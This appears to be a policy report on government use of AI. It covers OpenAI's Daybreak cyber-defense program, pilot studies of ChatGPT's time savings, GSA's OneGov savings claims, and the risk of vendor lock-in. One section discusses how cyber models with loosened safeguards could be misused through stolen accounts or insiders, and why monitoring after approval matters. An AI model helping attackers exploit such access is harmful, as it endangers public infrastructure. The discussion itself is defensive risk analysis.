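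Defenders won't lose their tools when attackers get similar ones, so "window" may be a misleading word for their advantage. If OpenAI keeps giving defenders its newest models first, they will keep a lead of several months. The better reason to hurry is that systems nobody has checked for years contain old flaws. Once a capable model is free to download, many more people can search for those flaws, and a utility that has already repaired its own will be much safer.

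### Results from governments

The clearest government figures come from the United Kingdom. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre held weekly sessions in which staff from nine government organizations used leading AI models to examine the government's public code. In a month they made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, about £32 per finding. According to the centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, teams fixed every critical weakness and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

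Teams in the exercise built their own tools, some using Anthropic's Claude, so it was not a test of Daybreak. The 407 also include problems that departments already knew about and had contained, and the £13,000 excludes staff time. Still, the exercise shows that ordinary government departments can use these models to find and repair serious flaws at a low token cost.

There is much less evidence from Daybreak's own government users. OpenAI wrote in September that Daybreak was improving the speed and quality of government defenders' work but gave no measurements. In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reported that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month, which doesn't show whether its networks became safer. No American state, city or utility appears to have published a count of flaws it fixed with Daybreak. The MS-ISAC pilot could provide the first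 such count in 2027.

### Who repairs the flaws?

Finding problems faster can make matters worse for a utility that already knows of more than it can fix. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* points out that many essential services also need more workers who understand how to protect physical equipment. A model might correctly recommend a software update for a pump controller, but someone has to know whether the pump can safely stop while the update installs. If the utility doesn't have the controller's code, it also has to wait for the manufacturer's fix.

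The British results support this objection. Source code review was the easiest of AISI's methods to start but came to take the most staff time, because experienced engineers had to separate serious reports from exaggerated or mistaken ones. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre likewise warned that agents produce possible findings far faster than people can check them.

OpenAI's work on open-source software shows a similar gap. According to OpenAI, by autumn 2026 its project with the security firm Trail of Bits and others had identified 1,885 issues and produced 661 patches. Maintainers had accepted 458 of those patches, or about one for every four issues. Some of the remaining issues may be duplicates or false alarms, and others may still be waiting for repair. The ratio has improved from about one in six in August, when OpenAI reported 858 issues and 143 accepted patches. But these projects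 had expert help that a rural utility would lack.

OpenAI recognizes the problem and offers two kinds of help, one of which is the training and hands-on support in the MS-ISAC pilot. An earlier program for water utilities also combined software and lessons with support from people. The Cyber Readiness Institute, a nonprofit, gave participants free coaches who met regularly with the employee responsible for security (Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*).

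The other option is to have a security company do the work. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner program in which firms such as Accenture, IBM and Cloudflare use Daybreak models on their customers' behalf. The partner keeps access to the models, agrees with the customer on what to test, and reviews the findings before anyone acts on them. This suits a town with no security staff, but OpenAI has not announced a government discount on the partners' fees, which could easily exceed the cost of the tokens.

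The training and support in OpenAI's program may help defenders more than the credits. The nine British organizations spent an average of about £1,400 each on tokens in a month. At that rate, $1 billion would pay for tens of thousands of organizations for six months, but few of them would have enough engineers to deal with the results.

### Could Daybreak help attackers?

OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and from the models' own behavior. An attacker who stole a Red user's account, or a dishonest employee of an approved organization, would have access to a model that completes nearly all the advanced requests in OpenAI's test.

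To limit misuse, OpenAI checks users, monitors their work and keeps the strongest models in the stricter tier. These measures help, but they can fail. OpenAI has apologized for a technical error in its verification process. It removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and told their owners to reapply, and it has not reported any misuse of those accounts. Organizations follow a separate process, so the error isn't evidence of a weakness in government approvals. It does show why monitoring has to continue after approval.

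OpenAI could avoid this risk by giving nobody access, but that would take a useful tool away from defenders and do little to stop attackers who use open-weight models. The benefits of offering Blue fairly clearly outweigh the risk, since its models still refuse almost all of the most dangerous requests. The case for Red is closer because a single stolen account could do more harm, so its stricter checks and higher price seem reasonable.

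Some officials doubt that OpenAI can control its models. On August 3, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced that 15 states were demanding answers from the company about the Hugging Face attack (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)). OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. Even so, a government that lets an OpenAI agent test its systems should set limits it can enforce itself, for example by keeping the agent on a network with no outside connection.

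### Relying on one company for defense

A security team that relies on Daybreak needs OpenAI to keep approving it, supplying the models and charging a price it can afford. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on February 1, 2027, so teams that use it there will have to switch models and check that their tools still work. Utilities on subsidized access may face a larger change about a month later, when OpenAI expects recipients to have used up the $1 billion.

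Brockman replies that giving defenders a capable tool soon matters more than which tool it is, and he acknowledges that OpenAI has plenty of competitors. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre similarly found in its trial that how teams organized the work mattered more than which leading model they used. Every model AISI tried found something worth fixing. A city can therefore limit its dependence on any one company by keeping its list of systems, its findings and its tests in its own records, where another company's model could use them.

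Water utilities in Texas can instead use Project Watershed 250, which the Trump administration launched on August 31. It offers them free security and AI tools for six months from 13 companies, including Microsoft, Google, Cloudflare and Dragos, a specialist in industrial systems. OpenAI is not among the companies named in Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026). Texas Cyber Command oversees the work, and federal officials plan to use the lessons when deciding whether to expand the program to other states.

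## Evidence of use, benefit and savings

Governments deciding whether to order ChatGPT will want to know how many public employees already use it, how much work it saves them and how much money the earlier deals saved. OpenAI and GSA have published impressive figures on all three, but most measure something slightly different.

### Access, eligibility and use

Three large numbers appeared in the September announcements.

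| Figure | Source | Whom it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 million | OpenAI | Government employees who already had access to ChatGPT |
| About 3.5 million | GSA | Federal employees with expanded access to AI tools under all of GSA's AI agreements |
| About 23 million | OpenAI | Public employees whose employers may order on the new terms |

GSA's figure of 3.5 million covers rival products as well as ChatGPT. It seems to be a count of everyone who could get access under the agreements. GSA presumably included military personnel, since the federal civilian workforce, excluding the Postal Service, is only a little over two million.

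OpenAI's figure of one million is closer to a count of ChatGPT users, but it still includes people who have never signed in. In February 2026, Massachusetts officials announced that they would make ChatGPT available to all 40,000 employees of the state's executive branch, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A decision like that can add 40,000 people to the total before any of them has used ChatGPT.

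Many employees also have a choice of tools. Rogers's *Considerations for GenAI Adoption* lists four that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has launched for its staff: ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the agency's own chatbot. A CDC scientist could have access to all four but use only one.

By early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor GSA appeared to have published how many government users were active, how many tokens they used, or how many orders had been placed since October 1. GSA may soon know more, since OpenAI reportedly has to give it usage data. Monthly active users and tokens per user would be much more informative than the number of orders, because an agency can order with no minimum and then use almost nothing.

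### Pennsylvania's 95 minutes a day

When OpenAI announced the $1 deal in August 2025, it cited a Pennsylvania pilot in which ChatGPT saved employees about 95 minutes a day on routine work. That figure is the employees' own estimate from a survey at the end of the pilot, reported in the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania's Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025).

Pennsylvania gave ChatGPT Enterprise to 175 employees at 14 agencies between March 2024 and March 2025. All had volunteered, and about half had never used ChatGPT. Researchers sent them surveys every other week for about eight weeks and invited them to weekly focus groups. 136 people gave direct feedback. The state paid $108,000 for licenses, training and support, according to Spotlight PA (2025), or about $617 per participant.

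On average, employees estimated that they spent 35 minutes a day using ChatGPT and saved 95 minutes. If they had already subtracted the time they spent using it, work that would have taken 130 minutes took 35. That is plausible for someone who drafts long documents. But participants had to guess how long the work would have taken without ChatGPT, and the state had no comparison group of employees working without it.

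It is also unclear whether the 95 minutes applies to every working day or only to days when people used ChatGPT. The difference could be large, because 48% of participants described themselves as sporadic users. Saving 95 minutes on two days a week adds up to just over three hours, compared with nearly eight hours over five days.

Another 30% were "superusers", who used ChatGPT consistently for many tasks, and 18% used it regularly for one or two. The remaining 4% had never started or had stopped. The state warned that the 4% was probably too low, because people who gave up on ChatGPT may have ignored the surveys. The same people would be missing from the estimate of time saved.

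At the start, participants predicted that they would use ChatGPT for six tasks on average, but they later reported about half as many. Some forgot it was available, and others were too busy to learn it, even though they thought it would eventually save them time.

Errors were another obstacle. One participant who asked ChatGPT legal questions found that its answers were "almost never correct" and that it cited cases that did not exist or did not contain the law it described. Others reported made-up links and trouble extracting text from PDFs. The state did not publish an error rate or the average time employees spent checking ChatGPT's answers. Today's models are much better than those of 2024 and early 2025, so the errors and the time saved would probably be different now.

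The state also described some results that are easier to verify. Employees used ChatGPT to help consolidate 93 information technology policies, more than 500 pages, into 34. Contractors had to comply with all 93, so the shorter set may save time even for people who never used ChatGPT. It is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from ChatGPT rather than from the decision to clean up the policies.

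Overall, 85% of participants had a positive experience. Pennsylvania has since given more employees access to generative AI. The state cautioned that its volunteers were not representative and that their results do not predict what other employees would experience.

### North Carolina's pilot

North Carolina's pilot was smaller and shorter. OpenAI supplied ChatGPT to the Department of State Treasurer at no charge (WFAE, 2025) for 12 weeks beginning in March 2025. Most of the 36 participants worked in either the division that reunites people with lost money or the one that oversees local governments' finances. *Lessons from NC Treasurer's Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (N.C. Department of State Treasurer, 2025) presents the results, which an institute at North Carolina Central University drew from surveys and interviews.

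OpenAI cited this pilot's finding that 85% of participants reported a positive experience. This measures satisfaction, not the amount or quality of their work. With 36 participants, one person's answer changes the result by almost three percentage points. Like Pennsylvania, the department cautioned that the participants were not a representative sample.

Participants also estimated that they saved 15 to 30 minutes a day in the first survey, and 30 to 60 minutes or more in the last. For example, they said that comparing audits took 20 seconds instead of 20 minutes, and that reviewing a vendor's audit request took 30 or 40 minutes instead of 90.

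However, one participant observed that when ChatGPT compared two documents, the changes it found were correct but not always complete. The 20-second comparison therefore saves nearly all of the 20 minutes if an employee only wants to know roughly what changed, but someone who needs to know about every change still has to read both documents, which could take most of that time.

State Treasurer Brad Briner said the university estimated that ChatGPT raised employees' productivity by about 10% in the early phases of the trial, according to Carolina Journal. In April 2026, the N.C. Department of State Treasurer (2026) put the gain at "up to 10%" in certain divisions and said it expected to repeat it across the department. Ten percent of an eight-hour day is 48 minutes, which is within the range participants estimated. The productivity figure may therefore come from the same survey answers rather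 than a separate measurement of output.

The N.C. Department of State Treasurer's *State Treasurer Briner* (2025) calls the study independent, but the department had announced in June that it would collaborate on the report with OpenAI and the university. The report also shares text with Pennsylvania's, which came out four months earlier. It quotes a "pilot participant" as saying "It made the final product more fitting for the target audience", and the same words appear in a longer quotation from a Pennsylvania employee. Both reports also put the share of satisfied users at 85% and the share of nonusers at 4%.

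The matching percentages could be a coincidence. The university thanked Pennsylvania for providing a model for its work, so its staff may have reused the layout and left the quotation in by mistake. Still, the overlap is a good reason to be cautious about the report's finer details.

The department later tested several AI products and now uses more than one. Its technology staff plan to track how well the products work. If the department publishes those records, they could be better evidence than the pilot, especially if they include finished cases and corrections as well as usage.

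### OpenAI's four other examples

In its September announcement, OpenAI listed four examples of what ChatGPT had done for public employees outside cyber defense. The evidence for them varies a lot.

OpenAI wrote that the CDC had sped up literature reviews that used to take days or months. Most initial reports took less than 30 minutes, and 92% of participating experts reported productivity gains.

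The example almost certainly comes from an evaluation of Deep Research, ChatGPT's web research feature. Rogers confirms that the CDC worked with OpenAI on such an evaluation, and the CDC's *Considerations for Agentic Research in Public Health* describes it as an internal, exploratory exercise in 2025. The CDC's guidance does not include OpenAI's two figures or the number of experts, so the 92% result could come from 11 of 12 people or 460 of 500.

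The CDC found Deep Research well suited to summarizing literature on new health threats, comparing policies and writing first drafts. But it told health departments that the tool "does not replace the depth or rigor of a traditional literature review". It also advised against using it when the necessary information is behind a paywall, as many medical journals are, or when an expert doesn't have enough time to check the output.

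The 30 minutes is therefore the time to a first draft, while the "days or months" probably refers to a finished review. Suppose a review normally takes an expert 15 working days. If ChatGPT writes a draft in half an hour and the expert then spends six days checking sources and filling gaps, the review takes about 60% less time. That would be an excellent result, but comparing the half hour with the original 15 days would suggest a saving of more than 99%.

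A test on dental research gives some idea of how much checking an AI-written draft might need. *Social determinants of health and periodontal disease in U.S. adults* compared AI-written summaries with a human-written systematic review of seven studies. ChatGPT-5.5 included 98% of the items on the paper's checklist but scored only 71% for fidelity to the original studies. Its score for unsupported content was 14%. The test used the basic chatbot, not Deep Research, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. Even so, the results show that a summary can look complete while misreporting what the studies found.

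According to OpenAI, Georgia's Department of Revenue now digitizes a tax form in 15 minutes, which used to take up to two weeks. No public study or state report seems to support this claim, and OpenAI did not link to one.

The claim is believable, since models are good at turning a document into code for an online form. But "as much as two weeks" describes the slowest cases, and OpenAI did not give the usual time. Some of those two weeks may also have been spent waiting. If a form sat in a queue for nine days and then took a programmer one day, ChatGPT saved the programmer less than a day of work, although the form was ready much sooner. It is also unclear whether the 15 minutes includes testing. A mistake in a tax form could affect thousands of people, so a careful department would spend longer than that checking the calculations.

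**North Carolina unclaimed property.** OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT had helped the state treasurer's office find potential unclaimed property worth millions of dollars, which "could be returned to residents". This example comes from the pilot described above, and its history is easier to trace.

Businesses sometimes hold money that belongs to someone they can't find, such as an uncashed paycheck or a forgotten deposit. After a set period they must turn it over to the state, which tries to find the owner. Some businesses never report what they hold, so the state looks for those businesses.

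Staff used ChatGPT to list businesses that might hold such money. *OpenAI Pilot Program*, by Naisbitt, Martin and colleagues, describes how staff asked it about fast-food franchise owners in North Carolina. ChatGPT ran 181 searches in nine minutes and produced the companies' names, locations and numbers of restaurants. Participants said that finding 25 franchise owners this way replaced hours of cross-checking.

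Once it has a list of companies, the state still has to contact each one, find out whether it owes anything, collect the money and locate the owners. In June 2025, the N.C. Department of State Treasurer (2025) said that it had identified companies that "likely" held unclaimed property and that, based on preliminary findings, the total could be in the millions. It did not publish how it estimated that amount.

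OpenAI described this accurately in September, but the headline of its earlier article, *A 12-week AI pilot for faster audits and more unclaimed property returned* (2026), suggests that owners had already received the money. Nothing in the article supports that.

At least one property owner benefited. A claim filed in May 2024 had stalled because the state couldn't reach the business that had reported the property in 2016, despite emailing it twice. In April 2025 staff used AI to find the company's current successor and a contact address, and the state paid the claim in June. Naisbitt and colleagues did not give the amount. Surveys of time saved would miss this benefit to the owner, who had waited more than a year.

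The state could measure the overall benefit by comparing the money it collected from companies ChatGPT found with what the same staff collected by their usual methods. It would also need to count letters sent to the wrong companies. Naisbitt and colleagues listed accuracy and unavailable information among ChatGPT's weaknesses.

OpenAI wrote that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used ChatGPT to speed up development of a "preliminary fusion-research model", doing in hours what could have taken months. OpenAI did not name a paper about the work. The example may come from a talk that Brian Spears, a physicist at the laboratory, gave at an OpenAI event.

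According to OpenAI's summary of that event, AI gives fusion researchers a better starting point, so they waste fewer expensive supercomputer simulations. Spears also said that AI models often can't tell when they have produced something meaningful until a person corrects them.

A preliminary model could be very valuable for this purpose even if it is wrong in places, because researchers will test it anyway. But building it quickly does not show that it predicts experimental results. OpenAI did not report how many simulations the laboratory avoided or how much sooner it got a reliable result, which would be the best measures of the benefit.

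### Why estimates and measurements differ

Most of the evidence from these projects is people's own accounts of how much time they saved. Suppose an employee believes a memo would have taken 60 minutes to write, finishes it in 20 with ChatGPT, and reports saving 40. If the employee then spends 15 minutes checking facts and a supervisor spends 10 minutes correcting the remaining errors, the government has saved 15 minutes. If the memo would actually have taken 45 minutes without ChatGPT, the government has saved no time.

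Estimates can also be too low. An employee may not notice that a clearer letter led to fewer phone calls from confused residents, because someone else answers the phone.

Two British evaluations of Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software, show how much the method matters. The Government Digital Service ran a trial with 20,000 civil servants in late 2024, and participants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade ran a trial of about 1,000 licenses over the same period. Its evaluators surveyed users, but also watched some of them do tasks and compared their work with that of colleagues without Copilot.

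Copilot users summarized reports faster and better than their colleagues. They also made presentations faster, but the presentations were worse. They were slower and less accurate at analyzing data in spreadsheets. Most users were still satisfied. The department found no evidence that the time savings had made it more productive.

These trials tested a different product with 2024 models, so the spreadsheet result in particular may well be out of date. Their main lesson for ChatGPT buyers is that surveys can miss a drop in quality. A survey would have counted the faster presentations as a success, and only a comparison of the finished work showed that they were worse.

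Saving time doesn't automatically increase output. If 100 employees each save 30 minutes a day, they save 50 hours a day in total, but the agency benefits only if they use that time for something worthwhile. A benefits office with a backlog can use it to process more claims. An office that has to wait for another agency may not finish anything sooner.

Checking the model's output takes time, especially from the most experienced staff. An official told GovCIO Media & Research that human review only matters if the reviewer has the right expertise and enough time. Without both, employees may approve whatever the model produces and report large time savings because they have stopped checking.

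Despite this uncertainty, ChatGPT doesn't have to save much time to be worth its price. If an employee costs an agency $50 an hour, $10 of usage a month pays for itself when that employee saves 12 minutes a month, and $100 of usage when they save two hours. Even if Pennsylvania's estimate was ten times too high, someone who used ChatGPT every working day would save more than three hours a month. Training, checking and mistakes can easily cost more than the tokens, so an agency should count them before deciding that the purchase was a success.

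A fairly small trial could answer most of these questions. An agency could randomly assign 200 similar cases to employees with and without ChatGPT, time the work from start to finish, and have reviewers grade the results without knowing which employees had ChatGPT. Pennsylvania and North Carolina did not run their pilots this way, perhaps because they wanted to find out what people would use ChatGPT for.

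### GSA's $1.68 billion in savings

When GSA announced the OpenAI agreement, it wrote that OneGov had saved the federal government about $1.68 billion since it began. About $1.4 billion of that, or 83%, came from AI agreements. GSA did not give the share from ChatGPT or explain how it calculated the total.

GSA's earlier totals also leave unclear how it calculated the savings. GSA's *OneGov Saves Taxpayers $1.1 Billion in First Year* reported savings of $1.1 billion for the program's first year, which ended in April 2026. Edwards (2026), in *Mike Lynch*, reported an estimate of $1.2 billion on July 17. On August 13, Birgit Smeltzer of GSA put the savings at $1.62 billion, according to Washington Technology's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B* (2026).

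An increase of $420 million in four weeks would mean that agencies were saving about $15 million a day. More likely, the July figure was already old, or GSA had received new data or changed its method.

The most natural way to calculate such a total is to subtract what agencies paid from the normal price of the same products. Dividing $1.4 billion by the 3.5 million employees with expanded access gives $400 each. ChatGPT Enterprise reportedly cost $191 per user per year before the $1 deal, so $400 is roughly the price of two such products per employee. This is consistent with GSA counting licenses for everyone covered, whether or not they use them, but doesn't prove that it did.

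If GSA did calculate savings this way, the total could be much larger than the amount agencies avoided spending. Suppose a department got ChatGPT for all 10,000 of its employees for $1 instead of $1.91 million. How much it actually saved depends on how many licenses it would have bought without the deal.

| Licenses it would have bought at $191 | What it would have spent | Saving counted against the normal price | Actual change in spending |
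|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1,910,000 | $1,909,999 | $1,909,999 less |
| 1,000 | $191,000 | $1,909,999 | $190,999 less |
| None | $0 | $1,909,999 | $1 more |

In the second case, the counted saving is ten times the real one. The other 9,000 employees got something useful, but the department had not been willing to pay $191 each for it. Their access is a benefit worth counting separately, for example by measuring how many of them use ChatGPT and for what.

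This problem will continue under the new agreement. The agency in the earlier example, with 1,000 users and $20 of monthly usage each, saves $300,000 a year compared with commercial prices. If it was paying $1 a year before, its spending has risen by about $120,000. GSA could accurately report the $300,000 saving while the agency's budget office worried about the increase in spending.

GSA's $1.68 billion total may leave out some savings. Smeltzer said that agencies might have used OneGov prices to negotiate better terms on contracts outside GSA. Washington Technology reports that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services has negotiated discounts beyond OneGov. Negotiating one price for all agencies presumably also saves staff time at each one.

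A discount can also lead to new spending. The Department of Transportation chose Google's office software under a five-year contract worth $89 million, FedScoop reported. Executives at Google and Carahsoft said that the savings from OneGov had made the contract possible. Whether the department saves money depends on what its old software would have cost and on the cost of moving 50,000 employees to the new one.

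Even if the $1.4 billion were exactly right, it would be a poor guide to future savings, because much of it came from the nominally priced trials that were due to end in September. For a realistic estimate of the next two years, an agency could list, before it orders, the employees it would have bought ChatGPT for at the commercial price. It could then count the discount on those employees' use as savings, and judge everyone else's use by whether the work was worth the bill.

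## Competing offers and the risk of dependence

Federal agencies can order several rivals to ChatGPT through GSA, some for less than a dollar. These prices make it easy to try another product, but they may also lead an agency to build its work around a product before it knows what the full price will be.

### What other suppliers charge

The table shows the chatbot offers on GSA's buying page, which the agency last updated on November 25, 2026. Microsoft's Copilot is not listed there, so its terms come from GSA's August catalog and may have changed since.

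| Product | Price | Offer ends | Who can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off tokens | December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
| Anthropic's Claude Enterprise | 40% off tokens | January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
| Google's Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal agencies |
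| xAI's Grok for Government | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |
| Perplexity Enterprise Pro | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |
| Microsoft's Copilot | Free for the first year | Varies | Federal agencies |

Google, xAI and Perplexity still charge nominal prices, as OpenAI did until September. Their offers end on February 28, March 14 and March 31, 2027, so agencies that use them will soon face the same change. Cities can't use any of the three, so they can choose only between ChatGPT and Claude.

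Google has already extended its offer twice, past end dates of September 30 and November 15. Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, reported that GSA's website showed the second extension two days after the offer had expired. If Google had let the offer lapse, an agency that relied on Gemini would have had little time to prepare.

Microsoft's offer is harder to compare with the others because it comes with discounts on the company's other products. The August catalog also listed 20% off Microsoft's Azure cloud service and a multi-year discount on Copilot combined with the company's top office package. An agency that took the multi-year discount could get a good price on Copilot but find it harder to change its office software later.

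For now, OpenAI charges far more than the competitors with nominal prices. The agency in the earlier example, with 1,000 users who each need $20 of usage a month at list price, pays OpenAI $10,000 a month. It could have Gemini until the end of February for 47 cents. It might keep paying for ChatGPT because its staff get better answers from it, because its managers doubt that three cheap months justify switching, or because it has come to depend on ChatGPT. The invoices would look the same in each case, so spending alone can't show how dependent an agency is.

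### Anthropic's new agreement

Anthropic charged $1 per user and extended that price by a month, to October 31 (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). On October 27, the company and GSA replaced it with a 40% discount on usage and no minimum spending.

The discount covers Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the Claude API, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026). OpenAI's offer does not clearly include its API. Governments can buy directly from Anthropic now, and the company expects to extend the discount to purchases through cloud providers in the coming months. Anthropic did not mention waiving a monthly fee per user, as OpenAI has. Buyers may want to ask about this, because even a small fee could matter more than the discount for employees who use only a few dollars' worth of Claude a month.

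Claude for Government has FedRAMP High authorization, one level above ChatGPT's, so an agency may be able to use it for files that are too sensitive for ChatGPT. But Claude Enterprise, the product named on GSA's buying page, was still going through authorization at the Moderate level in October. Federal buyers need to check which version of Claude is on the quote, as they do with ChatGPT.

Anthropic estimates that the discounts will save the government $1 billion but doesn't explain the estimate. If the savings come from a 40% discount on everything governments use under the agreement, they would have to use $2.5 billion worth of Claude at list prices and pay $1.5 billion for it.

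### Why 50% off can cost more than 40% off

For each dollar of usage at list price, an agency pays OpenAI 50 cents and Anthropic 60 cents. OpenAI is therefore cheaper for a task unless its list-price cost for that task is more than 20% above Anthropic's. That cost depends on the price per token and the number of tokens the model uses, and either can easily differ by more than 20% between the two companies.

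Suppose two suppliers offer to summarize the same case file on these invented terms.

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| List price per million tokens | $10 | $12 |
| Tokens needed | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Cost at list price | $1.00 | $0.72 |
| Discount | 50% | 40% |
| Cost to the agency | $0.50 | $0.43 |

Supplier B has the higher list price and the smaller discount, but the summary costs less because its model uses far fewer tokens. Differences like this are common because some models write much more reasoning than others before they answer. Suppliers also divide text into tokens differently, so the same file can contain more tokens for one model than for another.

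Mistakes can change which supplier is cheaper. If one in four of Supplier B's summaries is unusable, and the agency reruns each failed one until it gets a usable summary, each usable summary costs about 58 cents. Supplier A would then be cheaper if nearly all of its summaries were usable.

The time employees spend checking the work probably matters more than these price differences. At $50 an hour, the seven-cent difference between the two suppliers would pay for about five seconds of an employee's time. A model whose summaries took a minute less to check would be the better choice even if each summary cost 80 cents more. An agency can compare checking times by running both models on the same real tasks.

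### How a low first price can create dependence

Suppose a federal permits office gets a chatbot for $1 for a year. Staff learn which requests work well and save them. Someone builds a custom assistant that drafts letters in the office's style, a programmer connects it to the permit database, and the security team approves the connection. By the end of the year, the office has hundreds of saved projects, and its newest employees have never done the job without the chatbot.

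If the supplier then raises its price, a rival may charge less, but switching would require the office to retrain its staff, rebuild the assistant, move the saved work and get another security approval. A supplier that expects these hurdles to discourage switching can afford to lose money in the first year.

Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law specialist who welcomed GSA's changes to its AI clause, made this argument about the OneGov deals in a March 2026 paper. FedScoop reported that Tillipman thinks the deals may not tie agencies to one product in the traditional technical sense, but that habit already does. Tillipman told a webinar that most people stay with what they have because switching is a pain, and admitted to feeling the same way about a personal Claude account full of projects.

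Federal purchasing rules also warn officials about suppliers that bid below cost to win business and recover the money later. Tillipman advised agencies to negotiate long-term terms before the trials ended, because they would have less bargaining power afterward.

*The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (2026), by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, compares the $1 AI deals with an earlier Microsoft offer. In the early 2020s, after a series of foreign cyberattacks, Microsoft promised the federal government $150 million in technical services and a free security upgrade for a limited time. Once agencies had installed the upgrade, switching to a competitor was so cumbersome and costly that they had little choice but to pay for it. A former Microsoft salesperson said the plan succeeded beyond anything the company had imagined. ProPublica's original investigation concluded that Microsoft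 had designed the offer to bring in billions of dollars and keep competitors out. Microsoft said its only goal was to answer an urgent request from the administration.

The comparison is a fair warning, since the customer was the same and the first price was just as attractive. But security software runs throughout an agency's systems, and replacing it can leave gaps that attackers could use. A chatbot is easier to replace, at least while employees mostly use it to draft text and answer questions. The two cases become more alike when an agency connects AI agents to its databases.

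Security approvals may also be a bigger obstacle to switching vendors than they used to be. ProPublica reported that FedRAMP now operates with a minimal support staff, and that agencies often lack the people to review products thoroughly themselves. An agency that struggled to approve one chatbot may be reluctant to review a second. GSA defended FedRAMP, saying it has strengthened its oversight.

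Switching would cost the agency with 1,000 users roughly $240,000 if it needed four hours of retraining per employee and 40 hours to rebuild each of 20 custom tools, at $50 an hour. That is twice what the agency pays for ChatGPT in a year under the agreement. If it has to pay OpenAI's commercial prices after 2028, its yearly bill will be $420,000. A rival that offered the same service for $300,000 would save it $120,000 a year, so the agency would take two years to recover the cost of moving, and a manager with a one-year budget might reasonably stay with OpenAI.

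As with security findings, keeping saved requests and instructions in the agency's own files would lower that cost.

### What happened after the $1 offers

There is little direct evidence that federal agencies are locked in. By May 2026 they had placed more than 120 orders under OneGov's AI offers, according to Birgit Smeltzer of GSA, but an order doesn't show whether an agency could stop using the product. Geoffrey Sage, a procurement official at NASA, called AI a "necessity" in August and said OneGov had helped the agency prove the technology's value, FedScoop reported. His comments could mean that NASA depends on AI or only that it finds AI useful.

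FedScoop also cited a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organization had not approved. If an agency canceled ChatGPT, some employees might keep using it through personal accounts, where the agency's contract would no longer protect its data. The study is better evidence of dependence on AI in general than on any one supplier, since those employees might be just as satisfied with another approved chatbot.

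Wilkinson wrote in October that agencies were dealing with dependence on promotional pricing, but did not name one that had tried to leave and found it too costly. The Center for Procurement Advocacy, an industry group, warned instead in a September paper that agencies might use less AI after the discounts ended, or drop tools that had proved useful, because nobody had budgeted for the full cost. Washington Technology covered the paper in *Industry offers government a playbook for handling OneGov expirations* (2026).

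Both predictions may be right for different agencies. An agency that has built ChatGPT into its permit system will probably find the money to keep it, while one whose staff use it for occasional emails can easily give it up. The group's members include Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon, which would benefit if agencies budgeted more for AI.

Google could have raised its price in September but has kept charging 47 cents. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the lock-in argument, in which a supplier raises the price as soon as the trial ends. But OpenAI had just started charging for usage, so Google may have seen an opportunity to attract OpenAI's customers.

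GSA could learn much more by following the agencies that had ChatGPT for $1. It could find out how many placed a new order after October 1, how many tested a rival first, and why the agencies that didn't reorder left. An agency that compared products and chose ChatGPT again is not necessarily locked in, even if it now pays far more.

### Are agencies free to leave?

GSA denies in its FAQ that OneGov creates lock-in, saying that agencies can still choose the products that best meet their needs and that suppliers continue to compete, including for individual orders. This is true, and the duty to seek quotes gives agencies a regular reason to look at alternatives. But GSA doesn't address the cost of switching, which the permits office could be unable to afford even if it is free to switch.

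A stronger reply is that OpenAI requires no minimum spending. An agency can give its staff both ChatGPT and Claude, pay for what they use of each, and gradually move work from one to the other. With a fixed fee per user, it would pay twice for everyone who had both. The agency would still have to approve and support two products, so using both makes more sense for a large department than for a small office.

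Competition should also help hold prices down. In September, GSA's Laura Stanton invited more AI companies to join OneGov. But OpenAI's discount ends in December 2028 and Anthropic's in January 2029. GSA could use this timing to negotiate with both companies at once. If neither agrees to a new deal, agencies will lose both discounts just when they most need a cheaper alternative.

Contracts can also make it cheaper to leave a provider. Cloud companies often charge customers to move data out of their systems, but Microsoft waives those charges for Azure under OneGov, and Google halves some of its charges. Neither OpenAI nor GSA appears to have announced a similar promise for ChatGPT, which would cover saved conversations and custom assistants.

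GSA's draft AI clause tried to guarantee that agencies could move to another supplier, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. An agency should check whether its own contract still has that guarantee, and ask what format it would receive its data in. A file of old conversations is a useful record, but the agency couldn't use it to rebuild an assistant that was connected to a database.

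### USAi, GSA's own platform

GSA's USAi service could lower the cost of switching because it gives federal agencies access to several companies' models through one shared platform. GSA launched it in August 2025 as a free way to experiment with AI. Since September 2026, agencies have paid a platform fee plus the cost of the models they use. GSA's buying page doesn't give the amount of the platform fee.

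*What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (Bracken, 2026) covers an October webinar where Ryan Palmer, GSA's architecture lead for AI, explained what agencies get for the money. GSA handles the purchasing and testing, which can save an agency months of security approvals and trials. Palmer added that GSA wants to pass its OneGov savings on to USAi's customers.

An agency that changes models within USAi can presumably avoid a new purchase and much of the security work, and its staff don't have to learn a new system. That would make it much easier to leave a model's maker. But agencies pay no platform fee when they buy ChatGPT through the September agreement, so a small office that is happy with ChatGPT may pay more through USAi.

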